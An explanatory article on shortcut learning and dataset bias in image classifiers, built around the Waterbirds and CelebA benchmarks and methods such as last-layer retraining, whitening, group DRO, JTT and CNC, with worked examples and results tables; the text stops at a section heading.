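# Dataset bias and shortcut features in learned image representations, and whether self-supervised and self-labelling methods inherit them

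## Dataset bias, shortcuts and learned image representations

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the images used to train a model and the images it will be applied to. In the standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model trained on them can score well by detecting grass, and it then misses a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects such failures from across machine learning and attributes them all to networks learning decision rules that work on standard tests but fail under other conditions.

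The problem goes by many names. Some researchers call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary body language. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that several research communities pursue the same goal under different labels and mostly cite only work from their own community. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the terms in their survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage*. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data, and shortcut learning occurs when a model exploits it. Group robustness is the aim of performing evenly across subgroups, and simplicity bias is one reason models fall short of it.

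### Encoders, representations and linear heads

An image classifier usually has two parts, an encoder and a linear head. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand, called the representation. The linear head is a single layer that computes a total for each class by multiplying every number in the representation by a weight and adding the products. The classifier predicts the class with the highest total. Nearly all the computation happens in the encoder, and the head can use only the information that a weighted sum can extract from the representation.

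Researchers use linear probing to judge an encoder separately from the classifier built on it. They freeze the encoder, compute the representation of every labelled image, and train a new linear classifier on those representations. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) follows this usual procedure, with 100 passes over the training features. It repeats each probe with five random seeds because even such a small classifier varies from run to run. A linear classifier can do little by itself, as *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) points out, so its accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the representation.

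### Training with and without labels

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the weights of a model $f_\theta$ to make its average error on the $n$ training images as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Every image has equal weight. The formula has no term for the background, the camera or anything else that happens to correlate with the label.

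In supervised learning, people label each photograph, for example as "waterbird" or "landbird", and the encoder and head train together to predict those labels.

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on a task whose answers come from the images themselves. Early tasks included colouring in grey pictures, working out how far a picture had been rotated and solving image puzzles (*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, 2022). Contrastive learning instead makes two views of each image using augmentations, which are random changes, such as cropping or recolouring, that the encoder learns to ignore. It trains the encoder to give the two views similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. Self-supervised encoders are now strong enough that *DINOv3* (2025) evaluates one by its frozen features on tasks as varied as depth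 estimation and video classification. An encoder trained without labels can still learn to rely on the background, even though it has no link between label and background to learn from, because two crops of one bird photograph often share the background as well as the bird, and the encoder can use either to match them.

Self-labelling is a form of self-supervised learning that alternates between two steps. First, an algorithm groups the images into clusters, which many methods require to be the same size. The network then trains to predict each image's cluster number, called a pseudo-label, as if a person had assigned it. If the clusters follow the background of the images, the network learns to predict the background.

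### Features, groups and worst-group accuracy

A core feature is a property of the image that determines the label, such as a bird's shape. A spurious feature, such as water in photos of waterbirds, is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A spurious feature that a model relies on is called a shortcut.

Ordinary testing cannot show whether a network has learned a shortcut or the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to distinguish drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the training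 images equally well: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also fit a test set drawn in the same way as the training set, and most benchmarks draw their test sets this way, by splitting one collection at random.

A more revealing test divides the images into groups. A group is the set of images that share both a class and a value of the spurious feature, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, one of them waterbirds on land. A conflicting example is a training image in which the spurious feature points to the wrong class. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

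$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g}\, \mathrm{Acc}_g$$

Accuracy on the worst group can be far below the average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard network to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Gender was the spurious feature, as only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. On the test images, the network scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It had scored at least 99.9% in every group on the training images, so the problem could not be seen from training accuracy.

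### A worked example

A training set might contain 100 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The background matches the label in 95 of them. The other five are conflicting examples, in which a waterbird stands on land or a landbird appears over water. Shape is in principle enough to tell the two types apart, but some birds are distant, blurred or half hidden, so we assume that a model can classify 90% of photographs correctly from shape, whatever the background.

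| Rule | 95 agreeing images | 5 conflicting images | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A classifier that uses the background makes five errors, and one that uses shape makes ten. Standard training minimises average error, so it favours the background. However, the classifier that uses shape has a worst-group accuracy of 90%, compared with 0% for the one that uses the background.

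If misreadings of shape are independent of the background, the shape and background cues disagree in about 14 photographs out of 100. On average, the background is right in 9.5 of those and shape in 4.5. A model that gets only a yes-or-no reading from each cue is therefore most accurate on these data when it always follows the background. Using shape as well helps only where the shape reading comes with a degree of confidence, as when a bird fills the frame.

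Whether relying on the background is a fault depends on where the model is used. If a share $q$ of the photographs there are conflicting, the background rule scores $1-q$, while shape still scores 90%. Shape is more accurate once $q$ exceeds 10%, and at $q = 50\%$ the background rule is no better than guessing. Where $q$ stays at 5%, the background rule is more accurate on average, but it still misclassifies every waterbird photographed on land.

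Large networks can reach zero training error whichever rule they use, by memorising the photographs that the rule gets wrong. A network that uses the background has five to memorise, and one that uses shape has ten. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that training tends towards solutions that memorise fewer examples, which again favours the background. They tested this on 3,000 artificial data points in which a spurious cue agreed with the label 90% of the time and was much less noisy than the core cue. They gave each group equal total weight in training, which should have removed the spurious cue's advantage. It largely did for small models, the best of which had a worst-group error of 28.5%, but very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers balanced the data so that the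 spurious cue agreed with the label only half the time, increasing model size no longer raised the worst-group error.

### Why networks take the easier cue

In the worked example, the network relies on the background because it predicts the training labels better than shape does. If every bird were in plain view, shape would predict every label correctly. Minimising average error would then favour shape, but a network might still use the background.

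Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, compared simple and complex cues on artificial data. Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules, and the paper measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. The simple cue needed one piece and predicted the label 95% of the time. Each complex cue was a number on which the two classes alternated in seven bands, so it needed six pieces, and it predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on the complex cues alone reached 100% test accuracy, but when the simple cue was also present, the same networks reached only about 95%. Scrambling the simple cue reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance, while the complex cues had no influence on their answers. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not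 help.

The same result held for images that stacked a handwritten digit with a small photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly, and replacing the photographs at random did not affect their performance. Yet the photographs were informative, since one of the four networks, trained only to tell the cars from the trucks, reached 95.4%.

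The loss is part of the explanation. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. Each image corrects the network less as the probability the network gives the right label approaches one. When the digit alone brings that probability close to one, almost no correction remains to teach the network about trucks. Ye and colleagues add in their survey that features learned early in this way delay the learning of core features, and that traces of them stay in the representation even after the network has learned better ones.

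These experiments are artificial by design. Nobody can list all the features in a real photograph, let alone count the cuts each one needs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say the early evidence came from such composites because "feature" had no general definition. They define the term rigorously and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real spurious features are usually simple, which is plausible for backgrounds.

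In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) replaced the single idea of simplicity with two quantities, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the training label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input, which depends on factors such as the cue's scale, how often it is repeated and how much computation it takes to recover. Their measure, shortcut bias, is the model's reliance on a spurious cue minus that of a statistically optimal classifier on the same data, since even an optimal classifier would make some use of a correlated spurious cue.

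Using artificial data, the researchers varied each cue's reliability and availability separately. When a core cue and a shortcut were both right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. They still favoured a shortcut that was right only 85% of the time if it was sufficiently more available, and deeper networks showed more of this bias. The researchers then represented the two cues as a coloured circle and a coloured square. ResNet18, a common image network, relied too much on the circle when it covered four times the area of the square, even where its colour was the less reliable guide. Size is therefore a likely reason why backgrounds matter so much, since they usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. Tests on photographs of birds supported this. Accuracy on images with a conflicting background rose when the researchers made the bird larger, blanked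 out patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the label. A strongly biased dataset may therefore encourage reliance on a spurious cue in two ways, by making the cue more predictive and by making it easier to learn.

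### Where a bias can sit

The simplest source of bias is the data, as when the background matches the label in 95 of every 100 images. Collecting more images in the same way does not help, because the background still matches the label just as often. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcut opportunities. A bias may also come from the training task. Training a model to match two crops of one photograph can favour any property the crops share, whether or not that property is linked to a class.

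The encoder can also introduce bias. In the stars-and-moons case, the fully connected network took a location shortcut that a convolutional network would have avoided by design, because it applies the same filters at every position. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models trained without labels to flag unusual inputs and found that many gave correct answers for the wrong reasons. This was due more to the models' structure than to the data, because the structure left them unable to detect the relevant features however much data they had.

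*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the linear head, or probe, has a simplicity bias too. Among all the heads that classify the training images correctly, the usual training procedure tends towards the one with the smallest squared weights. If the background is spread five times as widely across the representation as shape is, a weight one fifth the size has the same effect on the output, and its square is only one twenty-fifth as large. The head therefore relies on the background even when the representation also encodes shape. Whitening, which rescales the representation so that every direction has equal spread, removes this preference and improved robustness in their tests.

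Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively free of bias towards available cues, which seems to contradict the argument of Holstege and colleagues. The difference probably lies in the data. Hermann and colleagues' classes overlapped, so no linear rule could fit every example, and making a cue larger only made its weight smaller. Holstege and colleagues consider classes that many linear rules separate perfectly, where the choice between rules depends on the size of their weights. A representation with thousands of numbers and a modest set of labelled images is closer to this second case.

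A training method inherits a bias if its representation fails on examples that conflict with the bias about as much as a supervised one does, amplifies the bias if it fails more, and reduces it if it fails less. Researchers usually measure this failure with a linear head, so the comparison is fair only if both encoders get the same kind of head, trained on the same images. A low score may also be due to the head rather than the encoder. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a biased classifier's frozen representation often still contains enough of the core features for the task, so that retraining the head can correct much of the error without changing the encoder.

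## Waterbirds: a bird classifier that relies on the background

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds benchmark with a deliberate shortcut, the background, for the same 2019 paper that measured the blond-hair classifier. They took bird photographs from CUB, a collection labelled by species, cut out the birds using its pixel-level outlines, and pasted them onto scenes from a second collection, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background.

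| Training group | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

The counts come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which assigns them to the groups in reverse order. This must be a mistake, since Sagawa and colleagues give 56 as the number of waterbirds on land.

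In the validation and test sets, unlike the training set, half of each class appears on each background, so that the rare groups contain enough images to measure. To report an average that reflects the training data, researchers weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. Poor accuracy on a rare group therefore barely lowers the average. If accuracy on waterbirds on land falls from 100% to 60%, the average drops by less than half a percentage point.

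Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, starting from weights already trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs. With standard training, the network classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy, but only 60.0% on the worst group. After a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A rule that used only the background would score about the same, so the network seems to learn the background first and the birds later. Other teams report worst-group accuracies between 69% and 75% for standard training with the same architecture and different settings, so an improvement is only meaningful when compared with the same team's baseline.

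According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script matched fragments of species names and so mislabelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds (presumably because "Western" contains "tern"). By that paper's figures, roughly one "waterbird" in twelve is a landbird. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) found many backgrounds that are hard to tell apart, such as small ponds that mostly reflect the surrounding trees.

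### CelebA, the companion benchmark

CelebA consists of ordinary photographs of celebrities, rather than composites like those in Waterbirds. Its training set contains 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

The correlation is more lopsided than in Waterbirds, since women make up 94% of the blond images but only about half of the dark-haired ones. A classifier given only the person's gender could do no better than label everyone dark-haired, which is right 85% of the time. Gender is useful only in combination with hair. A network gains a little average accuracy by requiring stronger evidence before it labels a man blond, but it then misclassifies more blond men.

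### Does the encoder fail, or the head?

When a network misclassifies waterbirds on land, its encoder may never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it may have learned this but the head gives the information too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues first trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation between bird type and background, then tested each network on ordinary composites and on the same kind of bird against plain grey.

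| Training images | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Without backgrounds, the networks trained on biased data recognised birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. Even the network that had never seen a conflicting example reached 94%. The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned a link between scenery and label, yet its worst-group accuracy still fell to 75.2% when scenery appeared. Unfamiliar clutter can apparently lower worst-group accuracy about as much as a shortcut does.

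### Last-layer retraining

The more direct test is to replace the head and leave the encoder alone. Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network on the skewed training set in the standard way.
2. Throw away the head and freeze the encoder.
3. Build a small group-balanced set from the validation images, keeping all of the smallest group and sampling an equal number from each of the others.
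4. Compute the representation of each of these images and fit a new linear head to them by logistic regression.
5. Measure average and worst-group accuracy again on the test set.

The balanced set is small relative to the length of the representation, so a head could easily overfit it. To prevent this, the researchers penalise the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. They also fit heads on ten random balanced subsets and average them.

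Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Some loss is expected because the spurious feature helps on data that resemble the training set. Group DRO, which retrains the whole network using a group label for every training image, reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

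The encoder was unchanged, so its representation already contained the information the new head used to recognise waterbirds on land. The old head had given more weight to the background than to this information.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then asked whether more elaborate training produces better encoders. On Waterbirds, their standard network scored 68.8% on the worst group and their group DRO network scored 90.6%. After they refitted both heads on balanced data, the scores were 91.1% and 90%, so nearly all of group DRO's advantage had been in the head.

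Retraining the last layer does not remove the background from the representation. Izmailov and colleagues also trained a linear head to predict the background, and it was about 91% accurate even in its worst group. As *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out, this retraining changes how much each feature contributes to the prediction but leaves the spurious feature as easy to decode as before. Anyone who later trains another head on the same encoder with skewed data can expect it to rely on the background again.

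### Balancing the groups without group labels

DFR needs someone to label the background of each image in the balanced set, which presupposes that somebody has noticed the shortcut. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the network's own mistakes instead. Their method, AFR, trains the network on 80% of the training data and refits the head on the remaining 20%, giving image $i$ the weight

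$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ compensates for unequal class sizes, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly mistakes count. The images must be ones the network was not trained on, because it classifies its training images almost perfectly in every group. A further penalty keeps the new head close to the old one.

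With $\gamma = 4.4$, an image whose correct class the network gave a 5% probability has about fifty times the weight of an image of the same class given 95%. Most of the badly predicted images are conflicting examples, so the groups' total weights are nearly even. On Waterbirds, each group received between 15% and 31% of the total weight.

AFR reached 90.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds but only 82.0% on CelebA. On CelebA, the network often misclassifies blond women as well as blond men, and the women outnumber the men so heavily that they receive most of the extra weight. The same refit with weights that balanced the groups reached 86%. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find a better weighting from the class labels and the original predictions, but it could not balance the groups either. AFR still uses some group labels to choose its settings, though it needs very few. Five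 labelled images were almost enough on Waterbirds, where DFR with so few did worse than standard training.

Some earlier work suggested that refitting the head helps even when the new data are as skewed as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority images separately for training and refitting, from 1 in 20 up to equality. Refitting brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the training data. They conclude that AFR works because it balances the groups implicitly. They also found that a head refitted at a given ratio performed about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio, which is further evidence that skewed data mainly harm the last layer.

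### Why the scale of a feature matters

Holstege and colleagues took a different approach in their September 2026 paper. They kept the skewed data and changed the representation. Their argument starts from the preference of a linear head for small weights, which they express as a cost:

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the representation along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is the change in the head's output when the representation moves one standard deviation in that direction. Dividing by the variance means a smaller penalty for relying on high-variance features, whether or not they are spurious.

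Whitening removes this discount by re-expressing the representation along uncorrelated directions and dividing each by its standard deviation, so that every $\lambda_k$ equals one. Standardisation, which gives each number in the representation unit variance, does not achieve this because the numbers remain correlated. For example, a hundred of them might rise and fall together with the background, while only one tracks the shape of the bird. A head that gives each of the hundred a weight of 0.01 then gets the same effect from the background as a weight of 1 would give it from shape, but the sum of its squared weights is a hundred times smaller.

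On Waterbirds with a fine-tuned ResNet-50, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation, so standardisation was about ten points worse than no preprocessing. Whitening also improved results on CelebA. The researchers gave the two classes equal total weight but used no group labels to fit the head or choose its settings. Since the encoder and the training images stayed the same, the gains are evidence that the head contributes to poor worst-group accuracy, and this evidence does not depend on group-balanced data.

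Dividing by a very small standard deviation amplifies directions that contain only noise. In a simulation, plain whitening did badly when there were about as many features as images. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a statistical correction for unreliable variance estimates, but its benefit on the real benchmarks was not statistically significant.

Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a text benchmark in which negation words are the spurious feature, perhaps because such words are not a high-variance feature. It also did no better than standardisation on CelebA with an encoder pretrained by DINO, a self-supervised method. That comparison used only three training runs, and the researchers had first fine-tuned the encoder on CelebA's labels, so it is weak evidence about purely self-supervised features.

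Adding whitening to DFR or AFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The Waterbirds gain may be partly due to an unusually hard set-up, in which the validation set is as skewed as the training set and contains only 13 waterbirds on land, leaving each balanced head 52 images to learn from. More fundamentally, the method assumes that high-variance features tend to be spurious. When the core feature varies most, whitening removes a helpful preference for that feature.

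### How far the conclusion reaches

The strong results on Waterbirds depend heavily on ImageNet pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and, without training the encoder on Waterbirds, fitted only a new head on balanced data. It scored 88.2% on the worst group, against 92.9% for an encoder that had also trained on Waterbirds. The gap was smaller, 94% against 94.3%, for ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that has many of the bird types among its classes. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights was not competitive. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence that skewed data teach an encoder the core feature, since most encoders already represent that feature after pretraining, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning. Supervised pretraining did best in their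 comparison, but self-supervised pretraining came close, so the pretraining does not need labels.

Better evidence comes from networks without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues used Shah and colleagues' stacked images, which place an easy digit above a harder picture. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted head recovered the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always agreed, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group. Refitting still worked well if the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck, because the encoder had not represented that core feature well enough.

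Images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs are also harder for the encoder. On satellite images sorted by land use, the best refitted network of Izmailov and colleagues reached only 50.6% accuracy in its worst region. On chest X-rays, refitting the head often did not improve results, apparently because the original head already weighted the features well.

A pasted background is also an artificial shortcut. *SpurLens* (2025) raises this problem for models that answer questions about images without any training on Waterbirds. These models do worse when bird and background conflict, but that may be because the composite images look odd rather than because the models rely on the background. For trained classifiers, the CelebA results are somewhat reassuring, because refitting the head worked on that dataset's unaltered photographs.

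Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the same methods rank differently on different benchmarks. DFR, for example, came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark. To find out why, they measured how much of each benchmark's difficulty is due to the spurious correlation. Their statistic is the logarithm of how many times more probable the correct labels in the worst group are under a model trained with more weight on small groups than under a standard model. It was 1.32 for Waterbirds, 2.39 for CelebA and −0.47 for NICO++. The spurious correlation is not what makes NICO++ hard, so DFR's low rank there is not evidence against it as a remedy for shortcuts. Someone whose model does poorly on one group should therefore establish that a shortcut is the cause before refitting the head.

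## Training methods that reduce reliance on a shortcut

Last-layer retraining leaves the encoder unchanged, so it cannot help when the encoder does not represent the core feature. Other methods train the whole network and give conflicting examples more influence during training. Some need a person to label the groups, while others infer which examples conflict from a biased model's mistakes.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

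Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average loss of standard training with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and every training image needs a group label. Training only on whichever group is worst at the moment would be unstable. The algorithm instead keeps a weight $w_g$ for each group and repeats two steps:

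1. Raise the weights of groups with a high loss, then rescale so that the weights sum to one:

$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} w_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

2. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g w_g L_g$.

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the group weights change. With $\eta = 0.01$, each update raises the weight of a group with a loss of 1.5 by about 1.4% relative to that of a group with a loss of 0.1. After 100 such updates, the relative weight has grown fourfold.

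Reweighting groups by their loss, as group DRO does, has little effect by itself in a large network, because the network can memorise the rare images and bring every group's training loss close to zero. With ordinary settings, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, but on CelebA it reached only 41.1%, the same as standard training. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by stopping training early or by greatly increasing the penalty on the squared size of the network's weights. With the stronger penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Standard training with the same penalty fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because a network that cannot fit every image gets the lowest average loss by fitting the common groups at the expense of the rarest.

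Models also generalise less well on small groups. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The researchers therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training still gives the small group more weight once the raw losses are equal. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

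A simpler option is to sample images from each group equally often during training. After similar tuning, this scored 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Equal sampling gives each group a fixed weight, which does not guarantee equal losses because some groups are harder to fit. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights always exist when the loss is convex (roughly, when it has a single valley), but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks. In a two-image counterexample, every choice of fixed weights gives a worst loss of 1.0, even though a compromise solution has a worst loss of 0.6.

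Group DRO also has to train slowly. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) obtained 86.7% on Waterbirds with a very low learning rate, but 77.3% with a higher one and a weaker penalty. They attribute the drop to balanced sampling, which repeats the small groups so often that a fast-learning network fits them before it has seen most of the examples in the large groups.

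Their alternative, progressive data expansion (PDE), starts with a balanced subset and then adds the remaining images a few at a time. It rests on an analysis of a small two-layer network in which the core and spurious features have strengths $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$, and a share $\alpha$ of the images agree with the shortcut. The network learns the spurious feature first if

$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3\,(2\alpha - 1)$$

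When $\alpha$ is one half, the right-hand side is zero and the pull towards the spurious feature cancels out. PDE reached 90.3% on Waterbirds and 91.0% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, training on the balanced subset alone, which has only 224 images, gave 86.9%, another sign that the benchmark is easy for a pretrained encoder.

### Using a biased model to find conflicting examples

*Learning from Failure* (2020) (LfF) trains two networks side by side without group labels. One is deliberately biased. Its loss is the generalised cross-entropy, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct class and $r$ is a constant between zero and one:

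$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^{\,r}}{r}$$

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{\,r}$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the image's label. This gives more relative weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. With $r = 0.7$, an image with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual weight, while an image with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. A network usually learns the shortcut first, so this loss increases its reliance on the shortcut.

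The other network trains on ordinary cross-entropy, with each image weighted by its relative difficulty:

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

Here $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the debiased network. Suppose the debiased network gives the correct class a probability of 50% for each of two waterbirds, while the biased network gives it 99% for the bird on water and 5% for the bird on land. The bird on water then gets a weight of about 0.01, and the bird on land about 0.81. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classes this as "be different" supervision, since the final model has to differ from a deliberately biased one.

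*Just Train Twice* (2021) (JTT) separates the two stages:

1. Train a network in the standard way, with enough regularisation to stop it memorising the training set.
2. Collect the training images it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network on all the images, counting each misclassified one $\lambda$ times.

The first network needs no special loss because it already learns the shortcut under standard training. Running the stages in sequence also avoids alternating updates between two networks, which the paper describes as generally destabilising.

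LfF and JTT change only how much each image counts in training. CNC, introduced in *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022), acts on the representation directly. It also begins with a regularised standard network and records that network's prediction for every training image. It then trains a second network on batches built around one image, the anchor. The positives are images of the anchor's class for which the first network made a different prediction than for the anchor, and the negatives are images of other classes for which it made the same prediction. If the anchor is a waterbird on water, the positives are mostly waterbirds on land and the negatives are mostly landbirds on water.

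For an anchor with representation $z$, the contrastive loss is the average over its positives $z^+_m$ of

$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z^+_m/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{z \cdot z^+_j/\tau} + \sum_{k} e^{z \cdot z^-_k/\tau}}$$

where $z^-_k$ are the negatives and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls as the anchor moves towards the positives and away from the negatives. Training combines it with ordinary cross-entropy on the class labels.

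The justification is a bound on how much the loss of a class's worst group can exceed the class average. Apart from a sampling-error term, this gap is at most a constant times the distance between the groups' representations. If waterbirds on land and on water have nearly the same representation, a head with weights of limited size will produce similar outputs for both.

A contrastive loss does not remove a shortcut unless the pairs are chosen to counter it. When Zhang and colleagues selected positives and negatives by class alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, no better than standard training, compared with 88.5% for CNC. With CNC's pairs, the estimated amount of information about the background in the representation fell almost to zero. On CelebA, the estimate for gender fell only by about half. Last-layer retraining leaves such information in place, so CNC's encoder should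 be safer for someone who later trains a new head on skewed data.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Both teams took the LfF figures from earlier work, and Deng and colleagues did the same for JTT.

| Method | Group labels to train? | Group labels to choose settings? | Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues | Waterbirds, Deng and colleagues | CelebA, Zhang and colleagues | CelebA, Deng and colleagues |
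|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | No | 62.6 | 70.0 | 47.7 | 45.0 |
| LfF | No | Yes | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| JTT | No | Yes | 83.8 | 86.7 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| CNC | No | Yes | 88.5 | – | 88.8 | – |
| Balanced subset only | Yes | Yes | – | 86.9 | – | 86.1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 89.9 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 86.3 |
| PDE | Yes | Yes | – | 90.3 | – | 91.0 |

All the methods improve greatly on standard training, but small differences between them mean little. Group DRO's reported accuracy on Waterbirds varies from 86.7% to 91.6%, a range wider than its lead over CNC. Group labels also affect average accuracy. On CelebA, CNC and group DRO were level in worst-group accuracy, but group DRO averaged 93.9% overall and CNC 89.9%.

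Some of the improvement may come from balancing the classes rather than from finding a shortcut. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites work in which class balancing, either by discarding images from the large classes or by sampling each class equally often, improved group robustness. Only 15% of CelebA's training images show blond hair, so a method that gives extra weight to hard images will tend to give extra weight to the blond class as a whole. Class balancing is therefore a useful baseline for any method meant to find examples that conflict with the shortcut.

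### Group labels for choosing settings

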